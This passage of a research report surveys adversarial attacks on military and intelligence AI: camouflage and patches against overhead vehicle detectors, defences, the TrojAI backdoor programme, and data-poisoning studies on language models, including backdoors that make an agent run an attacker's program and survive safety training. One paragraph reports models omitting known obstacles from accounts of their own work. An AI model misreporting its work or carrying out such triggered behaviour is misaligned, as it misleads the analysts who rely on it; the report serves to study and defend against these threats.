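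Strips around the car were less effective on the street, with ratios of 0.43 and 0.75. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placement and changes in viewpoint alter the strips' position relative to the car, while a roof patch moves with it. They conclude that strips work best on screen and roof patches in the field. This reversal depends on the measure, because on screen the strips reduced confidence more than the roof patch did (by 86 against 73 per cent), but the roof patch reduced average precision slightly more. Their finding that simulating weather while designing a patch makes it weaker also depends on the measure. The weather-trained patches reduced confidence less, but in every position they reduced average precision more.

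### How much of the effect comes from the pattern

A patch on a car's roof hides part of the car, whatever its pattern. In Woo and Lee's test, a random pattern on the roof reduced average precision 72 per cent as much as the optimised pattern did. They attribute the fall mainly to the optimised pattern, but this result contradicts that for the roof patch. Their claim is better supported for strips on two sides, where the random pattern reduced average precision only 37 per cent as much.

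Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed a two-metre decal for a flat surface on top of a vehicle, using only colours that their printer could reproduce. They tested it in a simulated city, using a control of the same size throughout. The test set contained 2,534 views of three vehicles that they had not used to design the decal. They tested the decal on 11 models, two of which the attacker fully knew. Four of the 11 were detectors, which draw a box around each vehicle, and the other seven were *segmentation* models, which label every pixel as vehicle or background.

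The table shows how many of the vehicles that a model found without a decal it lost when one was added.

| Model | Lost with the optimised decal | Lost with the control decal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 (segmentation, unknown to attacker) | 76.8% | 17.3% |
| SegFormer-B0 (segmentation, known) | 12.7% | 0.1% |
| RetinaNet (detector, known) | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| YOLOv8n (detector, unknown) | 4.1% | 3.7% |

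Optimising the pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points for any of the four detectors, even with a less realistic set of colours. A study without a control could have reported RetinaNet's 5.1 per cent as the attack's success rate, though two-thirds of it came from the presence of a decal, whatever its pattern.

These detectors resisted attack much better than YOLOv3 did in Woo and Lee's test. One likely reason is that Shrestha and colleagues had trained them on the same simulated city they were tested in, while Woo and Lee's detector had been trained on other places and did poorly on the test street even without a patch. The decal also had to meet stricter limits on colour and appearance. The simulation's sample is small because its thousands of views show only three test vehicles.

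Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal and put it on two die-cast model vehicles. They took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal, at distances scaled to imitate a view from the air. In the 21 pairs whose scaled altitude fell within the simulated range, RetinaNet detected the vehicle every time despite the decal. If the pairs were independent, the decal's true success rate under those conditions would be below 13.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But they came from only seven camera positions, and seven independent trials without a success would put the limit at 35 per cent. The simulated success rate for views from nearly overhead was 12.1 per cent, so the test was too small to show whether the decal works less well in the physical world. At closer range, outside the simulated altitudes, the decal succeeded in one of two usable pairs.

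The physical test used small models near the ground, and Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying its limit to full-size vehicles outdoors. But they cite other evidence that attacks are harder in the field. Hartnett and colleagues tested printed patches against overhead detectors and concluded that the real threat may be lower than earlier work suggested.

### Repainting the whole vehicle

A pattern covering the whole vehicle gives an attacker more surface to alter and need not look like a poster. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to repaint vehicles in photographs so that they resemble their surroundings and confuse a detector. The US Army Research Laboratory funded the work, and some of its staff took part. The test on overhead images used 728 pictures of cars in New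 Zealand, with each pixel covering 12.5 centimetres of ground.

The attacker had full knowledge of one detector, either Faster R-CNN or ViTDet, and Fang and colleagues also tested the resulting camouflage on other models. The table gives average precision, averaged over two styles of camouflage. One style copies the ground next to the car, and the other copies something common in the wider scene, such as trees beside a parking lot.

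| Detector | Original cars | Camouflage designed for Faster R-CNN | Camouflage designed for ViTDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 98.3% | 22.9% | 11.4% |
| ViTDet | 97.8% | 33.7% | 12.4% |
| YOLOv5 | 97.4% | 32.3% | 38.6% |
| YOLOv8 | 95.4% | 19.3% | 25.2% |

Keeping the detector secret would have helped little here. Faster R-CNN even did worse against camouflage designed for ViTDet than against camouflage designed for itself. Camouflage made without the detector in mind left average precision between 52.9 and 92.4 per cent, so blending in does not fully explain the result. On the same pictures, two older kinds of patch left Faster R-CNN at 89.2 and 96.5 per cent, so the near-total failure of YOLOv3 in Woo and Lee's study may not extend to other detectors.

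These figures overstate what paint could do, because the generator makes a new camouflage for every photograph, using its angle, light and background, while a real vehicle keeps the same paint all day. Fang and colleagues partly tested this, using pictures taken mostly from the ground. They pasted camouflaged vehicles into new backgrounds of the same general type, and average precision was 38.2 per cent, compared with 99.5 per cent for the original vehicles. The effect was still large, but the vehicle's angle and shading did not change.

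In the physical test, a projector shone the camouflage onto a 3D-printed car 18 centimetres long, fixed to a whiteboard in a nearly dark room. All nine scenes photographed from overhead counted as successes, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 72 per cent. A detection also counted only if the detector's confidence reached 0.948, a threshold chosen because it worked best on ordinary images. All scores were below 0.22 for the style that copies the adjacent ground, so the car would have escaped detection at almost any normal threshold. Scores for the other style were below 0.55, and some might have passed the usual threshold of 0.5. The experiment shows that the patterns can still work when projected onto a three-dimensional surface and photographed, but it does not test paint, sunlight or an aircraft.

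Fang and colleagues also asked people which edited vehicle best matched its surroundings, and their method usually won. The participants already knew where the vehicle was, so the result doesn't show whether an analyst searching a picture would miss it.

### From the screen to the field

Resolution has the clearest effect. At 5.6 centimetres per pixel, the resolution Shrestha and colleagues designed their decal for, two metres span about 36 pixels. At 30 centimetres per pixel, typical of the sharpest commercial satellite images, they span about seven, and most of the pattern blurs away. A better camera therefore helps the analyst but also preserves more of the attacker's pattern. In the simulation, the decal hid 69 per cent of vehicles from SegFormer-B0 at altitudes of 19 to 30 metres, but only 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. These altitudes don't apply directly to military aircraft, because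 a long lens can give a high-flying aircraft as much detail as a small drone's camera.

Viewing angle matters almost as much for a pattern on top of a vehicle. The success rate fell from 29 per cent within 10 degrees of vertical to 7 per cent at 30 to 40 degrees, and to zero beyond 60. Light made less difference in the simulation, with rates of 17 per cent in the morning, 12 at midday and 11 in the evening, though the weather was always clear.

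Printing has a less predictable effect. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were about 46 per cent less vivid than the requested ones. Over repeated runs, restricting the design to printable colours nevertheless made the attack clearly stronger against three of the six standard segmentation models, though weaker against two of the four detectors and a model that takes text prompts. In their tests, neither the number nor the vividness of the colours explained the gain.

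An attacker's pattern is also less likely to succeed if it has to work everywhere. When Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate printable decal for each of 24 pictures, all 24 succeeded. A single decal for all vehicles succeeded in 42 per cent of the same pictures. Studies that tailor the pattern to each picture will therefore look much more alarming than a test of one object that someone has to print in advance.

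Attackers can recover some of the loss by designing for varied conditions. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents clothing patterns for hiding people from drones. On screen, the pattern hid people from Faster R-CNN 93 per cent of the time when trained on people at several sizes, and 59 per cent otherwise. Results were uneven against detectors the patterns were not designed for. A version designed for YOLOv8 succeeded 67 per cent of the time against that model but 14 per cent against YOLOv9.

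*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang et al., 2026), which studies vehicles seen from the ground, attributes much of the remaining gap to simulators that oversimplify light and materials. It also notes that designers usually optimise a pattern's average performance, so the pattern can still fail at particular angles or in particular lighting. Camouflage designed with more realistic lighting and a search for those conditions lowered average precision in physical tests by 6.1 points more than the best earlier method.

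### Defences and their numbers

Adversarial training is the best-known defence, but it is hard to use when labelled pictures are scarce. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) found it highly unstable with the few hundred images that a single site usually provides. They developed a less resource-intensive method that trains a detector in three stages. The detector learns first from ordinary pictures of the site, then from pictures with everything outside the labelled cars blacked out, and finally from a mixture of both. In the last two stages, the cars also carry patches with random patterns. The blackout discourages the detector from relying on the background, and the patches teach it to recognise cars even when something is on their roofs.

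They trained YOLOv3 on 780 pictures of the side street that Du and colleagues had used, and tested it on 63 more. The table shows the detector's average confidence in detecting the cars. The attacker designed the "transferred" patch for the undefended model. For the last column, the attacker also knew the retrained model.

| Defence | No patch | Transferred patch | Patch designed with knowledge of the retrained model |
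|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary training on the site | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Three other defences | 0.91–0.96 | 0.31–0.48 | at most 0.30 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Of the three other defences, one looks for patches and masks them, one compresses the image to remove fine detail, and one uses randomised smoothing. Wang and colleagues attacked all three with a patch designed for the underlying retrained detector and did not adapt it to the added defence, so an adaptive attack might have done even more damage. The attacks on ARMOR were designed against it, and the most effective of several variants lowered its confidence to 0.48, just under the usual threshold.

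ARMOR's lead nearly disappears when measured by average precision. After ordinary training on the site, the detector's confidence in cars with the patch designed against it averaged only 0.14, but its average precision was 95 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for ARMOR. The patched cars scored low, but almost everything else in the picture scored lower. A lower threshold would therefore have recovered most of the cars with few false alarms, but an agency that keeps the default threshold of 0.5 may miss such vehicles. Lowering the threshold may not work elsewhere, because the test pictures came from the same fixed camera as the training pictures. Without training on the site, average precision under attack was only 19 per cent.

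ARMOR also worked against printed patches on real cars. Its confidence averaged 0.75, compared with 0.38 after ordinary site training and 0.01 for the undefended detector. In motion-blur tests with palm-sized toy cars, ARMOR's confidence with a patch was 0.59, well above the 0.23 of the detector with ordinary training, but without a patch it was only 0.65 against 0.95. Wang and colleagues did not test ARMOR against whole-vehicle camouflage, which has no patch for a defence to find. Fang and colleagues tried removing noise from images of such camouflage, but this raised Faster R-CNN's average precision only from about 16 to 29 per cent on their mostly ground-level pictures, compared with 85.6 per cent without camouflage.

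Repeated observation may help more than any change to the software. If a disguised truck has a 10 per cent chance of detection each time, 20 independent looks give an 88 per cent chance of finding it at least once. Consecutive video frames are far from independent, but passes on different days and from different angles are closer to independent. Analysts can also inspect a random sample of the pictures the software did not flag. A person can easily see a patch bright enough to confuse a detector, but cannot easily see camouflage that resembles its surroundings.

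### Radar, infrared and combined sensors

There is much less evidence on sensors other than ordinary cameras. A printed pattern changes colour, but a thermal camera records heat and radar records reflected radio waves, so it is not obvious how a roof decal could fool either. Attackers can, however, design for these sensors too. Researchers have fooled thermal person detectors with small heat sources, and in 2021 Yulong Cao and colleagues used a 3D-printed object to evade a driving system that combined a camera with *lidar*, which measures distance with laser pulses. Most published attacks on radar images alter the finished image by computer, which reveals little about what a physical object could do.

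*Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) tested systems that recognise drones by their radio signals. These systems turn the signal into an image of frequency over time and classify it. A specially computed interfering signal hid one drone model while the system still recognised most transmissions from three others. Random noise had a negligible effect in the digital tests, so the attack worked because of the signal's pattern rather than its power. It also worked when transmitted over the air, but the target drone stayed on a fixed channel, which made the task easier than it would be in the field.

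Combining sensors helps only if the system combines their outputs in the right way. Suppose a disguise cuts a camera's recall to 10 per cent while a thermal sensor still finds 80 per cent of targets, and the two make errors independently. A system that flags anything either sensor detects will find 82 per cent of targets. One that requires both to detect a target will find only 8 per cent, because an attacker needs to fool just one of them. However, if each sensor has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the first system's rate will be 9.75 per cent and the second's 0.25 per cent.

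### What GARD and SABER have published

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has run two programmes on these attacks. According to DARPA's *GARD* page, the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, responded to attacks that needed less and less knowledge of the target and still overcame defences. Its main public products are testing tools. DARPA (2021) released Armory, a testbed that runs defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios, and supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences. ExecutiveGov (2021) also lists a public set of photographs of real printed patches. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the agency passed the programme's defensive tools to the Pentagon's chief AI office. These tools let others test a defence, but they don't show how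 well any military recogniser performs.

The second programme, SABER, is meant to test military systems under realistic conditions. It starts from the premise that nobody knows how serious the danger is. According to DARPA, researchers usually test these attacks under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, and the attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, told DARPA that there is no well-developed way to assess the vulnerability of AI systems already in use on the battlefield.

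SABER will build a *red team*, a group that plays the attacker, and combine physical attacks with hacking and other methods. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes two test platforms: a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The red team must consider effects on several sensors, and DARPA will vary how much the team knows about the target, so the programme could fill two of the largest gaps in the public experiments. The defence association AFCEA describes four months of planning followed by nine months with four exercises, including repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles.

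No results from those exercises appear to be public yet, and some of the contracts are recent. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million award in February 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests.

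## Experiments on corrupted training data and hidden triggers

An opponent who can alter a model's training data can teach the model a mistake and trigger it later, whereas a patch or a coat of paint has to fool a model that somebody else has already trained. Many experiments show that corrupting the training data works, but there is disagreement over whether an outsider could do it to a model that an intelligence agency relies on.

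### How a model learns a hidden exception

IARPA's *TrojAI*, a web page about its research programme on backdoors, describes a hypothetical system that classifies people as possible soldiers or civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An attacker could train it to classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

Suppose the developer has 10,000 training photographs, and the attacker adds 100 of soldiers wearing the patch, each labeled "civilian". Training adjusts the model to match as many labels as possible. It can match the ordinary photographs by learning that fatigues mean a soldier, and the extra 100 by learning an exception for the patch. If hardly any other photographs show the patch, the exception barely reduces the model's accuracy on them.

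The agency then tests the model on 2,000 fresh photographs. If the patch appears in one ordinary photograph in 10,000, there is an 82 per cent chance that the test includes none, and the corrupted model can score as well as a clean one. A single patched photograph would lower accuracy by at most 0.05 of a percentage point. This is why, as IARPA notes, the trigger must be rare in normal use. The test is even less useful if the developer sets aside part of the corrupted collection for it, because some of the test photographs then carry the attacker's false labels and the backdoor's mistakes count as correct answers.

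A tester who knew the trigger could expose the backdoor by photographing a few soldiers wearing the patch. Without knowing the trigger, a tester has no realistic chance of finding it by trial and error. In a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, for example, a three-word trigger could be any of 125 trillion sequences.

Checking the labels may not help either, because in *clean-label* poisoning every label is correct. The attacker might add correctly labelled photographs of civilians wearing the patch, so that the model learns to treat the patch as a sign of a civilian. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found a further problem with inspecting examples one by one. Some sets of poisoned examples did not create a backdoor on their own but created a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The clean examples showed the model which feature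 went with the bad behaviour.

### The models IARPA built

IARPA launched TrojAI in 2019 to find backdoors in finished models. It addressed cases where an agency gets a model from a supplier or a public website and can't inspect the training data. Teams led by Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International built the detectors, and NIST and three other laboratories tested them. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), contains the largest public body of evidence on the problem.

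The evaluators trained 19,264 models for the contest, about half of them with backdoors. The smallest had a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. For the early image rounds, the evaluators pasted traffic signs onto street scenes, put a coloured polygon on some signs and changed those signs' labels. Some triggers worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour. Others tinted the whole picture. The evaluators also put polygons on signs that kept their correct labels, so that the model had to learn the exact combination the attacker wanted.

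Later rounds covered software that locates objects, classifies malware or plays simple games. In one example, a patch on a zebra made the model miss that animal but still detect the others. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, Kristopher Reese, the programme's manager, described a trigger closer to intelligence work, a red X beside a parked aircraft in an overhead image. He estimated that triggers in some test models worked 90 to 95 per cent of the time.

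Triggers for language models were harder to hide. A model trained on the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase whenever it saw the word "mercury", which revealed the trigger. The evaluators then taught models a less rigid response, such as answering a question properly and then moving on to an advertisement for an invented product.

A badly trained model makes mistakes that can look like a backdoor. The evaluators therefore required their models to meet a standard of accuracy and tried to make them resistant to adversarial examples. This was necessary for a fair contest, but it also made the task easier than checking a model someone has actually bought, which may look suspicious only because it was badly trained.

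### Scoring the detectors

The teams never saw the models used to score their detectors. They sent their software to NIST, which ran it on isolated machines, so nobody could inspect a model by hand. A team could resubmit about every 12 hours and adjust its detector to the hidden models by trial and error. NIST kept another set of models in reserve to measure how much this had inflated the scores.

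At first the main measure was *cross-entropy*, which penalises a detector heavily for being confident and wrong. Teams put much of their effort into calibration and learned to avoid extreme probabilities. The programme later switched to a measure of discrimination, the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a backdoored model higher than a clean one and is 0.5 for a detector that guesses.

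Even a detector with a high AUC will have low precision if backdoors are rare. If one shared model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a detector that finds 95 per cent of them with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent has a precision of about 2 per cent. An agency could still use it to decide which models to examine more closely, but not to prove sabotage.

### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

*Weight analysis* looks for traces of a backdoor in the model's parameters without running the model. The detector computes statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. A second program learns from labelled examples which patterns are associated with backdoors. The table shows the results of ICSI's version.

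| Type of model | AUC | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection, first round | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Malware detection, second round | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Game-playing agents, first round | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Game-playing agents, second round | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |

In the third malware round, ICSI's detector ranked models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was worse than the 0.69 that a detector would get by giving every model a 50 per cent probability. Object detection, the task closest to finding vehicles in imagery, also gave poor results.

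Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis gets worse as models grow. A large network has many parameters that contribute little to its main task, and a backdoor can spread thinly across them. Large models also yield more statistics, so the detector needs more labelled examples, but fewer are usually available. The evaluators released 1,000 example models for the first image round and 12 for the first language-model round. Weight analysis is easier if the attacker adapted a public model and the agency has the original, because the detector can examine only the differences.

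*Trigger inversion* looks for a trigger by working backwards from the behaviour it would cause. For the soldier classifier, a program would search for the smallest change that makes the model classify nearly every soldier as a civilian. In a clean model, the change would have to be large. If a small patch is enough, it may be the attacker's trigger or something close to it. This takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach, especially for the larger models later in the programme.

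The method has to assume something about what a trigger looks like. A search for small patches can miss a trigger that tints the whole image, and a search for fixed phrases can miss a trigger that depends on the subject of a conversation. A method that worked on images also needed substantial changes before it worked on text. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's large language models. This is much bleaker than IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), in which Reese said the teams were proving that the problem was not unsolvable.

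### Backdoors that nobody planted

Some of the triggers the detectors found came from patterns already in the training data, not from an attacker. If most cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a model may learn to recognise the grass. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural" trojans. An opponent can exploit one without altering the training data. If nearly everyone carrying a shopping bag in the training photographs was a civilian, a soldier might pass as one by carrying a bag.

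Finding a trigger therefore doesn't show that anyone planted it. The difference matters a great deal to a counterintelligence officer, because a planted trigger means a hostile supplier or a traitor, while a natural one means an unbalanced set of photographs. It matters much less to the person deciding whether to use the model, because the model fails when either kind of trigger appears.

### Repairing a model

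From 2022 the programme also worked on removing backdoors, since throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. NIST scored the attempts by *fidelity*:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of normal performance kept).

A perfect repair scores 1. The best entry on language models scored roughly 0.52, about what a method would get for cutting a trigger's success from 90 to 42 per cent while keeping 98 per cent of normal performance. This specialist method was only slightly ahead of an entry named after NIST's own example code, which scored 0.45. Two other entries left the models scoring 23 and 25 per cent on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, about what guessing would give.

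Reese told SIGNAL Media that *distillation*, which trains a smaller model to imitate the larger one, was a "pretty reliable" way to remove some triggers. The final report is more cautious about repair in general, calling complete removal unsolved and warning that defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean. An agency that never found the trigger has no direct way to check whether the repair worked.

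### The 250-document study

TrojAI's evaluators could poison as much of the training data as they liked, but an outside attacker would want to know how little is enough. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this for *pretraining*, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. The work was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

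The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on proportionally more text, up to 260 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words). The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each document began with an ordinary passage, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

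Inserting 250 poisoned documents into the training data worked for models of every size tested, but inserting 100 worked for none. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. If the required number of documents is fixed, large models are easier to poison, because their larger training sets offer more places to hide the poisoned documents.

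The researchers deliberately chose a harmless behaviour, gibberish output, partly because they could measure it without further training. An analyst would notice at once that a summary had turned into gibberish, so the attack could disable a tool but couldn't plant a false assessment. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

One of the study's smaller experiments did involve harmful behaviour, but during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse dangerous requests unless a trigger was present. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. An attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which usually comes from the developer or its contractors rather than the open web.

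### Harmful behaviour and later training

After pretraining, developers use *post-training* to teach a model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and use tools. The 250-document study did not test whether a pretraining backdoor survives post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

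One trigger was a string of unusual punctuation, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which would turn up naturally on that company's machines. After all the clean training, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of requests with the file path and 10.5 per cent of those with the punctuation. The 92.7 per cent figure is compatible with a success rate of only 8 per cent on each try.

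General benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean one 58.3. The most effective documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software fix, rather than showing a conversation in which the agent misbehaves. This makes them harder to filter out.

The attack needed far more than 250 documents. The punctuation trigger worked on 20 per cent of requests to a model trained with about 500,000 poisoned documents, a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, but on only 1.4 per cent with 2,500. Hu and colleagues did not test the much stronger file-path trigger at the lower rates. While 250 documents can break a model's output, nobody has shown that so few can make an agent attack its user after normal post-training. The command in this experiment would also fail on a classified network with no route to the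 attacker's server.

Other studies disagree about how much later training helps. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that simple safety retraining can remove several kinds of fine-tuning backdoor. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) says that nobody currently knows how to remove them effectively, citing a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived safety training.

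Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, help explain the conflict. Poisoning about 90 of 4,500 safety examples produced a backdoor that worked more than 90 per cent of the time. A later round of clean training on human preferences cut this rate to nearly zero. But when they also poisoned 1 per cent of the preference data, only about 22 poisoned safety examples were needed for a success rate near 100 per cent. Clean training had switched the backdoor off without erasing it. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that even harmless later training can strengthen a backdoor.

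Model size doesn't reliably predict vulnerability either. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, larger models were easier to compromise. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while a model eleven times as large kept less than 15 per cent. The two teams planted different behaviours and used different post-training, so an agency can't assume that either trend applies to its own model.

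### Ways into an agency's data

Attackers need the least access when they corrupt training data through public text. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of simulated comments, and 5.5 per cent of those then passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate of about 0.13 per cent.

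At that rate, placing 250 documents would require comments on roughly 190,000 pages, which automated software could manage. Placing the 500,000 that Hu and colleagues used would require nearly 400 million. Both figures are probably too low, because the estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments and ignores moderators. Advertisements failed completely because their text did not reach the extracted pages. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish triggers but preserved about two-thirds of false claims, which are more useful to an opponent who wants to mislead analysts.

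Attackers might corrupt an agency's vehicle detector through purchased or borrowed data, but they can't reach it through web comments if the agency trains it on its own satellite images. Large image collections often consist of links to other people's websites, and Reese and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy an expired web address and replace the pictures there. In the Lieber Institute article *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), US Army lawyer Aaron Conti considers the United States particularly vulnerable because its military systems use open, commercial and foreign data. Attackers could also work through contractors who label images, though Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied this route less.

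Attackers can use shared models to plant a backdoor without access to the training data. Someone can download a popular model, add a backdoor and upload it again under a similar name. An agency that adapts the copy may inherit the backdoor. This attack doesn't require web crawlers to collect poisoned data, but it does require a customer who is careless about which model they use. TrojAI was designed to address this threat.

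The Lieber Institute article, which argues that the United States should poison Chinese and Russian military AI, rates recruiting an engineer as the method most likely to succeed, but also as the hardest and riskiest. An insider has the best access, and can see which data the developers use, choose a trigger that suits the sensor and check that it works. This approach faces the usual obstacles of espionage, and the usual defences apply, such as vetting staff and limiting who can change what.

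### Is poisoning a strategic weapon?

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), argues that propaganda has to reach and persuade people, whereas poisoned data affects them through tools they already trust. Analysts and models also draw on the same sources, such as Wikipedia, so an analyst checking a model's answer may consult the same corrupted material. A backdoor can lie dormant until a crisis, and planting one may be cheap, while finding it is expensive and uncertain.

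TrojAI's results support the last point, at least for large models. The memorandum's four main cases are weaker evidence for a strategic weapon, because none involves a hidden trigger in a military or intelligence system. They are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users taught to produce abuse in 2016, two research cases, one on public data sets and one on the dosage of a blood thinner, and a Russian-linked network that spreads articles online. Reese and colleagues say that hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild, and that their checks of public model collections found no coordinated attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because the detectors work poorly on the largest models.

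Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting any document into a particular training set, rather than producing enough of them. An attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer. The company also thinks poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to a method.

The effect is also uncertain. Even the Lieber Institute article, which recommends poisoning, says only that it may make errors more likely and rejects the claim that it would "ensure misidentification". An outsider usually can't test the trigger on the real system. The poison has to enter the data and survive later training, the sensor has to pick up the trigger, and the agency must still be using the model when the crisis comes. If each of these four conditions independently had an even chance of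 being met, the plan would work about 6 per cent of the time, too rarely for a military operation to rely on it.

But an opponent doesn't have to rely on it. A state that is already posting material online can add triggers with little extra effort, put the patch on its vehicles and keep its ordinary camouflage. For the defender, a 6 per cent chance of blindness during a surprise attack is far above the 0.1 per cent threshold at which the air base in the earlier example should raise the alert. Hershkovitz's case is therefore more convincing as a reason for defenders to take precautions than as a prediction that attackers will get the result they want.

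Replacing a model every few months gets rid of a backdoor that someone put directly into the old one, but it does nothing about poisoned documents that remain in the archive the developer uses to train the next model.

Hu and colleagues recommend controlling what an agent may do, for example by requiring a person to approve risky commands, because this works whatever the trigger is. This is good advice for software that acts on a computer, but it doesn't help with the soldier classifier, whose harmful output is the word "civilian", which it also gives correctly thousands of times a day.

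## Experiments on language models that read intelligence sources

An opponent who can't alter a language model's training data may still be able to alter the text it is given to analyse. An agency that uses a model to summarise foreign news, captured files or intercepted emails is giving it text that hostile people wrote, possibly to mislead the model. Models also make mistakes when no one is attacking them, so experiments have to measure the damage from an attack against the models' ordinary error rate.

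### What makes a summary accurate

A summary can go wrong in several ways at once, whereas a classifier's answer is either right or wrong. If a model condenses 40 intercepts about missile launchers near the border into one page, each claim on the page should follow from at least one intercept. The page should also include the one call in which an officer mentions a launch date, even if the other 39 are about fuel and food. Phrases such as "very likely" should be well calibrated. If five officers are repeating the same rumour, the page should not present them as five independent confirmations.

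Support is the easiest of these qualities to measure, because a checker can split the summary into claims and look for each one in the sources. Even if only 2 per cent of claims lack support, a page with 30 claims has a 45 per cent chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, assuming the errors are independent.

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as fluent text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". A claim can have either fault without the other. A model that adds a correct fact from memory has written something accurate but unsupported. If it faithfully repeats a lie planted in its sources, the claim is supported but false, so comparing the summary with those sources will not expose the lie.

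An agency could use another model to make the comparison, but that model makes errors too. *PerHalluEval* (2025), which tests 12 models on Persian answers and summaries, measures separately the share of correct text a model accepts and the share of hallucinated text it catches. Subtracting these shares from 100 per cent gives the false alarm rate and the miss rate, respectively. If 2 per cent of claims are unsupported and a checker has the same error rates as the launcher classifier in the earlier example, about three-quarters of the claims it flags would in fact be supported.

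Omissions are harder to count, because testers must first agree on what a good summary would include. A model may also leave out problems with its own work. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found these two models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing what they had done. If a model can't open the folder of satellite reports and doesn't report the failure, an analyst may conclude that the satellites detected nothing.

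### How often models get facts wrong

There is little direct evidence on intelligence work. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for analysing public information, concludes that these tools have been demonstrated far more than they have been evaluated. The field largely lacks standard benchmarks, tests with hostile material, checks for hallucination and trials with human analysts.

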